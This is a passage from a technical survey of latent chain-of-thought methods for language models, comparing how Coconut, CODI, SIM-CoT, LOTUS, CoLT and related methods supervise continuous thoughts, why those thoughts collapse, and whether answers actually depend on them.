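$$I(Z;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid Z).$$

Here $H(S)$ is the entropy of the steps, and $H(S\mid Z)$ is the entropy that remains once the thought is known. No decoder can have an expected loss below $H(S\mid Z)$, because even a perfect predictor is left with that much uncertainty. For a decoder $q$,

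$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(S\mid Z)] = H(S\mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(S\mid Z)\,\Vert\,q(S\mid Z))\big],$$

and the KL term is never negative. Therefore

$$I(Z;S) \;\ge\; H(S) - \mathbb{E}[-\log q(S\mid Z)].$$

Chen and colleagues use this bound to explain why decoding is a good training signal. The entropy $H(S)$ depends only on the data, so lowering the loss raises the guaranteed minimum of information that the thought carries about the step. With eight equally likely steps, $H(S)$ is $\log 8$, or about 2.08 nats, so an average loss of 0.5 means the thought carries at least 1.58 nats.

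However, a thought can contain information about a step even if the model hasn't computed that step. In Coconut and CODI, the question determines the thoughts, so a thought can't contain more information about the step than the question does. A thought that stored a perfect copy of the question would contain just as much without any reasoning, and a capable decoder could then work out the step from the copy.

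The bound also puts no condition on where the vectors lie. Multiplying every thought by an invertible matrix leaves the mutual information unchanged, and a decoder trained alongside the model can learn to undo the multiplication. Using average embeddings as targets is much more restrictive, because the targets for 16-3-4=9 and 16-3-4=8 have to be close together. With a decoder, those two thoughts can be as far apart as is useful and can hold other information. In practice, SIM-CoT's decoder shares the language model's embeddings, so it probably decodes vectors that resemble those embeddings more easily at first.

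### Why reconstruction alone was not enough

Chen and colleagues tested the decoder on GPT-2 with staged replacement and with the answer-only loss. With staged replacement and one vector per step, the decoder raised the best accuracy from 31.2% to 34.9%. Two vectors per step did better still. The benefit was largest in the first stage, where only one step was latent and accuracy rose from 25.2% to 35.1%. With the answer-only loss, accuracy was 18.2% with the decoder and 18.3% without it.

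In the answer-only runs, the decoder's gradient changes what the thoughts contain, but it trains only the decoder to read them. The language model has separate weights, and only the answer loss trains it to use the thoughts when it answers. A model can satisfy both losses separately by storing "16-3-4=9" in $z_1$ for the decoder and guessing the answer from the question. Chen and colleagues compare such thoughts to isolated memory banks. They also found smaller gradients at the thoughts with the decoder than without it, which they take as a sign that the two losses interfere.

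Staged replacement trains the language model to use its thoughts, because a thought that contains "16-3-4=9" makes the remaining written step easier to predict.

SIM-CoT's published objective contains only the answer loss and the decoding loss, the combination that produced no gain in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But Wei and colleagues' experiments with SIM-CoT also used Coconut's stages or CODI's teacher, which train the language model on written steps.

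### Testing how much text can be recovered

Chen and colleagues trained their decoder, called a probe, on frozen thoughts from all their models together, so its loss can also be used to compare training methods. A lower loss means that more of the written step was already recoverable from the thought. The main probe is a GPT-2 model, and repeating the test with a small transformer and a simple two-layer network gave the same ranking. The table shows the small transformer's loss, including three values already mentioned.

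| Training of GPT-2 | Accuracy | Probe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stages, with decoder | 34.9% | 0.375 |
| Stages only | 31.2% | 0.722 |
| Answer only, with decoder | 18.2% | 0.775 |
| Answer only | 18.3% | 0.824 |
| Answer only, matched to average embeddings | 13.1% | 1.049 |
| Stages, matched to average embeddings | 23.2% | 1.097 |

The two best models also have the lowest probe losses. But the model in the last row has the highest probe loss and still beats every answer-only model by at least 4.5 points. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the information in the thoughts sets a strict upper limit on accuracy.

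The probe's setup may also affect the ranking. According to the paper's appendix, the probe reads the last of six latent positions after the model has received the earlier steps as text, whereas the decoding loss trained thought $k$ to hold step $k$. This mismatch could explain why the answer-only model scored only slightly better with a decoder than without one, even though the decoding loss trained its thoughts for nearly the same task as the probe's.

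A test of text recovery favors methods that train for text recovery, so the low loss in the first row mostly shows that the training worked. A thought that held only "9 eggs left, 2 dollars each" would be enough to answer the egg problem, but it would score poorly because a probe could not recover "16-3-4" from it.

Ouali and colleagues ran a test with a similar bias. They checked whether every intermediate result in the reference solution appeared in the decoded thoughts in the right order. Their method's thoughts passed on about half of the questions, more often than those of any other method. But they read their method's thoughts with the decoder paired with their encoder, and the other methods' thoughts by taking the most probable token from the model's output layer. Some of the difference in pass rates may therefore come from how the thoughts were decoded.

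### Reading the steps through the model's own output layer

A separate decoder isn't strictly necessary, since the language model already has a matrix that turns hidden states into token probabilities. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* introduces LOTUS, which trains its latent positions through that matrix. For the Llama models, LOTUS places six blocks of 25 latent positions after the question, one block for each reasoning step. The model processes all 150 positions at once and repeats this several times. If $E$ holds the learned input vectors and $H^{(t)}$ the hidden states after repetition $t$, then

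$$H^{(t)} = F\big(E + H^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad t = 1,\dots,6.$$

Each hidden state therefore goes back in at its own position, whereas Coconut passes it to the next one. After the last repetition, position $j$ of block $i$ has to predict token $j$ of written step $i$. With $T_{i,j}$ for that token and $N$ for the number of tokens scored, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\log \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h^{(6)}_{i,j}\big)_{T_{i,j}}.$$

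In the egg problem, seven positions in the first block have to predict "16", "-", "3", "-", "4", "=" and "9". The position that predicts "9" never receives "16-3-4=" as input, so the model has to compute the 9 in its latent states. SIM-CoT's decoder can instead do that calculation after it has read the correct operands.

LOTUS predicts each token separately, as C-MTP does, and this caused C-MTP to mix tokens from different solutions. The mixing does less harm in LOTUS because the model feeds back the full hidden states and never samples these tokens. The answer loss can also favor states that work together to produce the correct answer.

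On GSM8K, the 3B Llama model scored 70.0% with LOTUS, 62.3% with CODI plus SIM-CoT's decoder, and 71.5% with written reasoning. Without the step loss, but still with repeated parallel processing and Coconut's stages, LOTUS scored 63.3%. Adding CODI's distance loss raised this only to 64.4%, while adding the step loss raised it by 6.7 points. Applying the step loss through a separate decoder worked about as well on this model, at 69.9%, but did worse on smaller ones. On GPT-2, the score was 35.5% with the separate decoder and 44.1% with the output layer.

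LOTUS saves time by processing its latent positions in parallel rather than by shortening the reasoning, since it uses more latent positions than there are written tokens. On the 3B model, the latent stage took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for written reasoning. With solutions in ordinary sentences, accuracy was 68.1% for LOTUS and 68.4% for written reasoning, and the latent stage was 6.9 times as fast as written reasoning.

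A version with one position per step scored only 49.7%, but this isn't a fair test of whether a single vector can hold a step. The loss truncates each step to the number of positions available, so here it covered only the first token of each step, which is probably an opening bracket in this dataset's format.

The output layer's most probable token matched the reference solution at 70.9% of the scored positions, and the correct token was among the top five at 85.8%. The most probable token matched at only 9.4% of positions with the answer loss alone and 9.1% with the step loss alone. The latter result is surprising because the step loss trains exactly what this test measures. The paper explains that the answer loss coordinates the positions, but this doesn't seem enough to account for such a large drop.

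Readable thoughts can still lead to a wrong answer. In one test problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% done, a restart takes 20 minutes and she has to begin again. The correct total is 40+20+100=160 minutes. LOTUS's latent positions decoded to most of the right numbers, and the last block began with 160, but the model answered 180.

### Decoding the next step, and decoding backward

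*CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a decoder to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions about images. The model has only three thoughts. Each stands for a third of the written reasoning, divided by length, so a "step" here may not be a complete piece of reasoning.

In forward decoding, a small Qwen3 model has to write the next step from the current thought. In the egg problem, it would have to write "9\*2=18" from $z_1$, so $z_1$ would need to contain the 9. This is similar to what staged replacement requires, except that a separate decoder writes the step.

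In backward decoding, the decoder reads earlier reasoning text and produces a hidden state $\tilde h_k$, which the loss compares with the direction of the thought $h_k$:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\tilde h_k}{\lVert\tilde h_k\rVert} - \frac{\mathrm{sg}(h_k)}{\lVert\mathrm{sg}(h_k)\rVert} \right\rVert^2 .$$

A third loss trains a small network to predict each thought from the previous one. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of these losses on four benchmarks.

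| Losses added to the answer loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6% |
| Forward decoding | 68.0% |
| Backward decoding | 69.3% |
| Forward and backward decoding | 71.9% |
| All three | 74.8% |

In the second row of results, adding a decoder helped even without stages, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Thoughts trained on the answer alone again did no better than answering immediately, which averaged 63.9% on these tests. The decoder's different effect could be due to the larger model, the different tasks, or the requirement to write the next step instead of the current one, but no experiment tests these explanations separately.

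The result for backward decoding is hard to explain. Because of the stop-gradient on the thought, this loss can change only the decoder, which the researchers discard before testing. Without forward decoding, the loss should have no effect on the model's answers, yet accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Either the experiments didn't follow the published formula or the improvement had another cause. When combined with forward decoding, the loss could help indirectly by making the decoder better at reading the thoughts.

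Over eight benchmarks, CoLT averaged 79.1% and SIM-CoT 74.0% on the same base model. CoLT's accuracy on the four tests rose slightly with decoder size, from 74.8% with a 0.6B decoder to 75.4% with an 8B one. This suggests that SIM-CoT's losses with larger decoders are not a general problem.

### One written step per thought

A decodability loss needs written solutions that are already divided into steps, and it trains each thought to encode one of those steps. In the egg problem, the loss would penalize a first thought that held only 3+4=7, even though that thought would be correct and useful. The decoder would give "3" a high probability as the first token, but the reference solution begins with "16".

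The loss allows thoughts that hold several possible steps. If the training data contained two solutions to a question equally often, the decoder could give each solution's first token a probability of one half and then continue with whichever it received. But GSM8K-Aug usually has only one solution per question, so training does little to encourage thoughts that hold alternatives. Cui and colleagues compared four methods and concluded that strong supervision of this kind reduces the range of possibilities a thought can hold.

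LOTUS's thoughts retain traces of other solutions. The paper examined 341 training questions for which it had a second correct solution that was not in the training data. Numbers that occurred only in the second solution were among the five most probable tokens somewhere in the latent section 64.0% of the time. Their average loss at the best position was 4.28 (a typical probability of about 1.4%), compared with 0.07 (about 93%) for numbers that occurred only in the training solution and 8.16 for random numbers from other problems.

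Copying human steps may also limit accuracy. When Chen and colleagues gave every written token its own continuous thought, accuracy approached that of written reasoning but did not exceed it. They suggest that this kind of imitation can only be as good as the solutions it copies. The limit isn't strict, since SIM-CoT and LOTUS scored 2.1 and 1.4 points above written reasoning on GSM8K with GPT-2. On the larger Llama models, both scored below written reasoning.

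## When do continuous thoughts become identical or empty?

Wei and colleagues developed SIM-CoT's decoder after they saw Coconut's thoughts become nearly identical in a failed training run. Thoughts can also collapse by losing information about the problem, and either form of collapse can occur without the other.

### Measuring the two forms

Suppose one model's two thoughts for the egg problem are both (9, 2), meaning 9 eggs left and a price of 2 dollars. The thoughts are identical, but each contains everything the model needs to get 18. Suppose another model's first thought is (1, 0) and its second is (0, 1) for every question. These thoughts differ from each other but contain no information about the problem.

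The usual measures of similarity are the cosine of the angle between two thoughts and the average distance between all pairs of $K$ thoughts:

$$\cos(z_i,z_j) = \frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}, \qquad D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_2 .$$

The first model's thoughts have a cosine similarity of 1 and a distance of 0. The second model's thoughts have a cosine similarity of 0 and a distance of 1.41, so they look better by these measures even though they are empty.

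To measure how much information the thoughts contain, researchers train a probe to recover a fact about the problem from them. If the number of eggs left is equally likely to be any of ten values, a probe could always recover it from the first model's thoughts, but could get it right only 10% of the time from the second model's. A low score doesn't prove that the thoughts are empty, because they may store the information in a form the probe can't decode.

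Thoughts can be similar across the steps of one problem, which shows repetition, or across different problems at the same step. The second kind of similarity is closer to a measure of lost information, since a thought that is identical for every problem contains no information about any of them. Kshirsagar's chess model had this second kind, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992 across boards.

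### Adding latent steps to Coconut

Wei and colleagues trained Coconut on GSM8K-Aug and replaced each written step with a pair of continuous thoughts. Accuracy generally rose as they went from one pair to four. After they added a fifth, it dropped sharply, to 12.5% at its lowest, and then fluctuated. The collapsed model did worse than models that answer immediately with no latent steps, which scored 19.1% (GPT-2) and 28.8% (Llama 3.2 1B) in the same paper.

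The researchers also decoded the thoughts by applying the model's output matrix to them and looking at the eight most probable tokens. A working model's thoughts decoded to both numbers and operators, while the failed model's thoughts decoded mostly to numbers. In the egg problem, this would be like keeping 16, 3 and 4 but losing the minus signs.

The next table gives the average distance between thoughts and their average distance from the center of the vocabulary, which is the mean of all token embeddings.

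| Training run | Distance between thoughts | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 20.30 | 36.20 |
| Two pairs | 23.46 | 28.82 |
| Four pairs | 27.56 | 27.83 |
| Five pairs, working | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| Five pairs, failed | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| With SIM-CoT's decoder | 32.81 | 29.80 |

We can convert these averages into cosines measured from the center if we treat them as the distances for a typical pair of thoughts. Two points at distance $r$ from the center and $d$ from each other have a cosine of $1-d^2/(2r^2)$. This gives 0.50 for the working run with five pairs and 0.99 for the failed one.

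Wei and colleagues also treat the thoughts' greater distance from the center in the failed run as a sign of collapse. This sign seems less reliable, because the thoughts in the run with one pair were almost as far from the center and had not collapsed.

The collapse has been attributed to a lack of supervision for individual steps. But the successful run with five pairs apparently had the same training signal as the failed one. Missing supervision may make collapse possible, but something else must determine whether it happens, perhaps the random seed or a bad transition between stages.

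### Alternating and repeated thoughts

CODI and SIM-CoT can produce repetitive thoughts even when training succeeds. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the September 2026 paper that introduced PMPS, measured cosine similarity between the six thoughts that GPT-2 models produced on 100 random test problems. Its version of SIM-CoT adds the decoder to CODI.

| Method | Thoughts compared | Average cosine similarity |
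|---|---|---|
| CODI | First, third and fifth | 0.693 |
| CODI | Second, fourth and sixth | 0.800 |
| CODI | One from each of those groups | 0.250 |
| SIM-CoT | First three | 0.591 |
| SIM-CoT | Last three | 0.805 |

CODI's thoughts alternated between two groups on all 100 problems. The average over all 15 pairs, only about 0.45, does not show this alternation.

According to the paper, CODI's distance loss constrains only the state just before the answer, so each thought can move away from the previous one until the sequence alternates between two representations. This explains why the loss allows alternation, but not why training produces it. The model may finish its calculation early and then keep rewriting the result, which would fit Shen and colleagues' example about Walt's walks, where 28 appeared at every second latent position.

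SIM-CoT's repetition has a simpler explanation. Its decodability loss pairs each thought with one written step, so on a three-step problem, the last three of the six thoughts have no step to match. Of the training problems, 99.0% have fewer than six steps. The other losses still train the later thoughts, but they don't require those thoughts to differ. On 85% of the test problems, the last three thoughts were more alike than the first three. Checking whether the repetition starts later on longer problems would be a more direct test.

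PMPS showed neither pattern. The paper partly attributes this to the rule that every category must receive about the same total share. However, the method applies this rule across a whole batch, so the six thoughts for one question could all be in one category if other questions filled the rest. The loss for predicting the teacher's categories is a better explanation. If all six thoughts had the same category probabilities, they would give the same prediction for every teacher token, and the loss would be high whenever the tokens belonged to different categories.

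PMPS also worked better than CODI with more thoughts. With eight thoughts, CODI's accuracy fell to its lowest in the comparison, while PMPS remained competitive. With two thoughts, CODI did better.

### Are similar thoughts empty?

CODI is still useful even though its thoughts alternate. The GPT-2 model in these measurements scored 40.86% on GSM8K, about twice what GPT-2 usually scores when it answers immediately.

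Continuous thoughts can repeat even when the information needed for the answer is readable in them, as in one example from the PMPS paper. Janet pays 500 dollars for material and 800 for a jeweler's work, then pays 10% of the total for insurance. The correct calculation is 500+800=1300, 1300\*0.1=130, 1300+130=1430. SIM-CoT's third thought decoded most strongly to 130, and its last three thoughts had identical lists of top tokens, with 1300 first. Both numbers needed for the last addition were readable, but SIM-CoT answered 1330. CODI gave the same wrong answer, and PMPS answered correctly. The paper notes that these readouts show only part of what a thought contains.

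Small differences between vectors can also matter. The thoughts (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the second number encodes whether to add or subtract, the next layer can recover the instruction perfectly from that number alone. Subtracting the average of the two thoughts leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), whose cosine similarity is -1. A high similarity may therefore come mostly from a large component that all the thoughts share.

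Even when the input vectors are identical, the model can compute different things at each position, as it does with pause tokens. Later tokens attend to the states computed inside the layers at each position, and comparing only the input vectors leaves those states out.

The two kinds of measure can also disagree. In Coconut's working runs, the distance between thoughts grew from 20.30 to 28.34 as the model went from one pair of thoughts to five. Over the same range, Wei and colleagues report that the thoughts generally captured numbers, and especially operators, less accurately. The failed run gives much stronger evidence because the thoughts became alike, the operators disappeared and accuracy fell.

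### Predicting the next thought

Some remedies train the thoughts without asking them to match or reproduce any text. One is the third loss in CoLT, the method for questions about images, in which a small network $f$ predicts each thought from the previous one:

$$L_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(1-\cos\big(f(z_k),\,\mathrm{sg}(z_{k+1})\big)\Big).$$

To prevent collapse, Hu and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the target, as in CODI, so that training doesn't move $z_{k+1}$ toward the prediction.

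But the stop-gradient doesn't penalize collapse. If all the thoughts were identical, $f$ could return its input and the loss would be zero. The loss could also be zero if the thoughts alternated between two values, since $f$ could learn to turn each into the other. Only the other losses can push the thoughts to be different.

The loss nevertheless raised average accuracy on four benchmarks in every combination that the researchers tried.

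| Other losses, besides the answer loss | Without next-thought loss | With next-thought loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| Forward decoding | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Backward decoding | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| Both | 71.9% | 74.8% |

The gain was 2.2 points in the first row, the only test without text targets. This comparison measured only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the thoughts became less alike. The full method did best with three thoughts, at 74.8%, and declined slowly to 73.4% with eight, without a sudden failure like Coconut's.

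### Training for properties of a good thought

*Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) studies thoughts that one language model passes to another. A planner, a refiner and a solver exchange vectors, and the solver writes the answer. Training changes only the small networks that convert one model's hidden states into inputs for the next. In another version, a single solver passes thoughts back to itself.

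One argument is that the answer-only loss lets different questions end up with the same thought. If two questions have different answers but identical thoughts, and the solver sees only the thought, it must assign the same probabilities in both cases. Its lowest possible average loss is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which it reaches by giving each answer a probability of one half. But the proof assumes that the solver's answer depends only on the thought. In the single-solver version, the solver also reads the question, so it can tell the two cases apart.

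Seddik and Fard plotted the thoughts for 200 random examples in two dimensions as evidence of collapse. Thoughts trained only on the answer formed dense clusters that mixed thoughts from unrelated questions. This suggests collapse, but the plot leaves out most of the directions in which the thoughts could differ.

The REST method adds losses for four properties. The table shows how each loss, used alone, changed average accuracy over six benchmarks compared with the answer-only loss. The models exchanged thoughts for one round, and each range covers four weights for that loss.

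| Property | What the loss penalizes | Models of 1–2 billion parameters | Models of 3–4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | The receiver predicts something different from what it would predict after reading the sender's text | +2.4 to +3.8 points | +0.7 to +2.2 points |
| Minimality | The thought reveals too little of the sender's output or too much of its prompt | +1.4 to +3.1 | +1.2 to +3.1 |
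| Separability | The thought resembles those for other questions | 0.0 to +1.4 | -14.0 to -6.3 |
| Stability | A probe can't tell from the thought how uncertain the sender was | -0.1 to +2.3 | -17.8 to -7.2 |

Causality and minimality helped at every weight, but both use the sender's text. Stability uses the sender's uncertainty while it reads that text. Separability is the only one that works on the thoughts alone. It compares a thought's summary vector $t$ with those of the previous 64 training examples:

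$$L_{\text{sep}} = \log\sum_{k=1}^{64}\exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(t,t_k)}{0.1}\right).$$

Raising one cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 makes its term in the loss 2.7 times as large, so the loss acts mostly on the most similar thoughts. This directly discourages thoughts from becoming identical across questions, but it lowered performance in the system with three larger models. Their written output also became 27% to 50% shorter, which may have contributed.

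Separability was harmful in some cases, but with a single larger solver, the best setting added 1.5 points after one round and 4.3 after three. The gains after three rounds are hard to interpret because the answer-only baseline had become worse. The paper's largest gain, 7.5 points, came from combining causality and minimality in the three-model system. About 4.5 of those points came from one set of 30 competition problems, on which the baseline fell from 86.7% after one round to 60.0% after three.

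The separability loss may fail because it doesn't specify what should make two thoughts different. It pushes apart thoughts even when their questions need the same method. Training can also satisfy it by giving each question an arbitrary label that doesn't help the solver calculate anything.

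## Does the answer depend on what the continuous thoughts contain?

A continuous thought can hold a correct intermediate result and still have no effect on the answer. The model can attend to the question while it writes the answer, so it may not need the thoughts. *CALR*, the October 2026 paper on visual latent reasoning, shows that the usual training losses allow the thoughts to have no effect on the answer even when they have their own target.

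### The bypass argument

Let $z$ be the thoughts that the model produces from a question $x$, and let $C$ be the written solution. Most methods that give the thoughts an auxiliary target minimize a loss of the form

$$-\log p(y\mid x,z) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(z,C).$$

The first term scores the answer $y$, and the second compares the thoughts with the target. Suppose the second term is as low as it can go, so the thoughts for the egg problem match their targets perfectly. The model may still compute its answer in a way that gives the same probabilities whatever the thoughts are:

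$$p(y\mid x,z)=p(y\mid x,z') \quad\text{for any thoughts } z, z' \text{ that it can produce.}$$

If the model can answer well from the question alone, it can keep both terms low without using its continuous thoughts. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Mental Imagery That Matters* about models that alternate written text with vectors meant to represent images.

The argument shows only that the losses allow a model to answer without using its continuous thoughts. A model can ignore them without increasing its loss only if it does equally well without them. Small models don't on GSM8K, where CODI more than doubles GPT-2's accuracy compared with answering immediately. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model uses its thoughts.

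Luo and colleagues define the bypass as zero mutual information between the answer and the thoughts, given the rest of the input. This doesn't work as a test for deterministic thoughts, because the rest of the input determines them, so the mutual information is zero even when the model's answer depends entirely on them. A useful test has to change the thoughts while keeping the question the same.

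*CALR* sets two requirements for latent reasoning and tests each one. The answer relies on the thoughts if deleting them changes the answer's probabilities, and the thoughts carry valid reasoning if a fixed decoder can recover a correct derivation from them without seeing the question. A model could meet both requirements without using the derivation. It might need something in the thought positions only as a cue to answer, while the derivation they contain has no effect on the answer.

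### What each test can show

Researchers change the thoughts in four main ways. The simplest is to delete them and make the model answer immediately. If it still gets 18 for the egg problem, the thoughts weren't necessary, although the model may have used them when they were there and computed the answer another way without them. If it fails, the cause may be the loss of the thoughts' content, the loss of the extra computation at those positions, or just an input format the model wasn't trained on.

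Adding strong noise to the continuous thoughts destroys their content but keeps their positions. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is good evidence that the model bypasses the content when it answers. A drop is harder to interpret, because later positions attend to the noise, which may disrupt the rest of the computation.

Swapping in the thoughts from another problem avoids most of this trouble, since the model receives vectors similar to those it normally processes. If it then gives the other problem's answer, the thoughts determined the answer. But they may have contained only that answer, so the test doesn't show that they contained any reasoning.

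The fourth test uses the same set of thoughts for every problem, which keeps what thoughts have in common and removes everything specific to a problem. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model doesn't need problem-specific input vectors. But it can still compute something useful at those positions by attending to the question, as it does with pause tokens. Swapping only the input vectors doesn't rule this out either.

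### Adding noise

Cui and colleagues added noise to the latent input after the model finished its latent steps, just before it answered. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 36.97% | 20.61% | 99.40% | 99.40% |
| CODI | 55.57% | 27.45% | 100.00% | 99.60% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.03% | 10.08% | 100.00% | 97.60% |
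| CoLaR | 25.23% | 3.32% | 98.20% | 60.92% |
| Written reasoning | 61.74% | 0.03% | 90.60% | 0.40% |

The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in each of the vector's 2,048 entries, which gives it a typical length of about 4,500. The thoughts' average length was 44, so the noise overwhelmed them.

In the last row, the researchers added the noise only to the token just before the answer. The rest of the written solution was still in the input, yet accuracy fell almost to zero, which on ProsQA is far below what guessing would achieve. The noise must have disrupted the model's output in general, so we can't tell from the table how much of any drop came from losing the thoughts' content.

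The ProsQA results are easier to interpret. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT lost at most 2.4 points, so they could answer without intact thoughts. CoLaR fell most of the way to the level of guessing.

Coconut and CODI still solved 20.61% and 27.45% of GSM8K problems, somewhat less than the 31% to 33% that the same Llama model solves when trained to answer immediately. Most of the problems they still solved may therefore need no intermediate steps. When Cui and colleagues gave CODI no latent steps, it solved about 30%.

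The researchers conclude that stronger supervision of the thoughts reduces bypassing. The Llama results fit this conclusion, since SIM-CoT and CoLaR kept 18% and 13% of their original GSM8K accuracy, while CODI and Coconut kept about half. On GPT-2, however, Coconut kept the least, although its thoughts have no targets. Its accuracy fell from 34.09% to 3.79%, while CODI kept 20% of its accuracy, SIM-CoT 17% and CoLaR 15%.

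### Removing the thoughts

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained four pretrained models on ProsQA with Coconut's stages, then removed the thoughts and checked which of the two options each model assigned a higher probability. Comparing only the two options makes an unfamiliar format less likely to spoil the result.

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
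|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100.0% | 100.0% |

They also applied GPT-2's output matrix to its hidden states. The correct answer was the most probable category from the start of the latent section, but in a model that wrote out its reasoning, the next category in the chain was the most probable until the last step.

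Small models trained from random weights behaved differently. On a simplified version of ProsQA, removing the thoughts lowered a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% and a 12-layer model's from 91.2% to 34.1%. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained these models to name the $i$-th category on the path when given $i$ thoughts, so part of the drop may occur because a model with no thoughts names an earlier category instead of the answer. This would explain why accuracy fell so far below 50%.

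In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) ended the latent section early and recorded when the model's answer stopped changing. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that GPT-2 with Coconut needed none of its thoughts on ProsQA, and CODI needed 4% of them on average. On GSM8K-Aug, Coconut needed 69% and CODI 54%. A model with written reasoning needed 98% of its steps on ProsQA and 99% on GSM8K-Aug.

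Aswal and colleagues found a similar split between tasks when they removed the thoughts. CODI's accuracy on ProsQA was 80.0% with or without them, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.8% to 25.6%. A model trained with pause tokens instead of thoughts also fell on GSM8K, from 26.4% to 21.4%, when those tokens were removed. Removing thoughts may therefore lower accuracy partly because the model loses extra positions and a familiar format.

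Dilgren and Wiegreffe also checked whether latent reasoning helps when training is the same. They trained models that could answer immediately, write their reasoning or use continuous thoughts, so all three modes shared the same weights and data. On ProsQA and ProntoQA, continuous thoughts were never more than 0.4 points better than immediate answers. The advantage continuous thoughts usually have over immediate answers on these tests therefore seems to come from training on written solutions.

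The GSM8K-Aug results from this experiment are more surprising. Continuous thoughts beat immediate answers by 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2, but by only 0.9 points for Coconut on Llama, and immediate answers were slightly better in the other two comparisons. Written reasoning beat continuous thoughts in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. The early-stopping test shows that ordinary Coconut and CODI models do use their thoughts on arithmetic, but training one model in all three modes may have made it easier for the latent mode to rely on the immediate route.

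### Swapping thoughts between problems

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering many subjects. They paired each question with the reasoning the model had produced for a different question.

| Model | Written reasoning, own | Written reasoning, swapped | Continuous thoughts, own | Continuous thoughts, swapped |
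|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

The swap changed 8% to 23% of the answers given with continuous thoughts, so the thoughts had some influence, but accuracy hardly changed. However, the models had been trained to use continuous thoughts on ProntoQA, not MMLU, so there was little reason to expect their thoughts to contain anything useful about history or medicine.

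In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on questions where the correct option was C about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after ordinary training. They take this as evidence that Coconut encourages shortcuts. But they don't report results for a model trained on the same biased questions with written reasoning or immediate answers, and such a model might also choose C too often.

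Aswal and colleagues swapped the states inside the model, which also tests what it computes at the thought positions. They ran the model on two problems with different answers and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. They measured the effect as

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{before}}},$$

where each KL divergence compares the second run's answer probabilities with the first's, before or after the copying. The result is 1 if copying fully reproduces the first run's answer probabilities and 0 if it has no effect.

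Copying the states at the thought positions had almost no effect on ProsQA. On GSM8K, copying all of them together had the largest effect of any positions tested for both Coconut and CODI, even though the second question was still in the input. The GSM8K result gives stronger evidence than the noise test did that arithmetic answers depend on what the model computes at the thought positions.

The same researchers argue that whether a model uses its thoughts is a matter of degree. They found the directions in which a small change to a thought affects the loss most. On ProsQA, removing the thoughts' components along these directions didn't lower accuracy, but multiplying them by up to 100 changed Coconut's answers much more often than doing the same along random directions. The thoughts can therefore influence an answer that doesn't need them, though a model's response to such extreme inputs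 is poor evidence of how it uses ordinary thoughts.

### Removing one thought at a time

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced a single thought with zeros and let the model compute the later thoughts from it. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Coconut's answers changed more often than CODI's, and larger models' answers changed less often. In several models, replacing a middle thought had the largest effect.

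These rates probably understate how much the answer depends on the thoughts as a group. If the model stores a result in several of them, as Liang and Pan found in CODI, losing one copy does little harm. However, zeros are an unfamiliar input and can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

Li and colleagues also traced how changing one step affected the answer probabilities read out at later steps. In written reasoning, the strongest effect was usually on the next step. In continuous thoughts, it was often on a step further ahead, and in Coconut, changing an early thought frequently affected the last one most.

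### Readable thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions in the ten most probable tokens at each thought. In a problem where Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, Coconut's thoughts decoded to 30, 40 and 70 in order. For correctly answered GSM8K-Aug problems, they found a valid solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 24% to 36% for wrong answers. Solutions taken from other problems turned up at most 8% of the time. They also allowed the search to use numbers from the question. Without those numbers, they found a solution for only 8% to 17% of correct answers in three of the four models.

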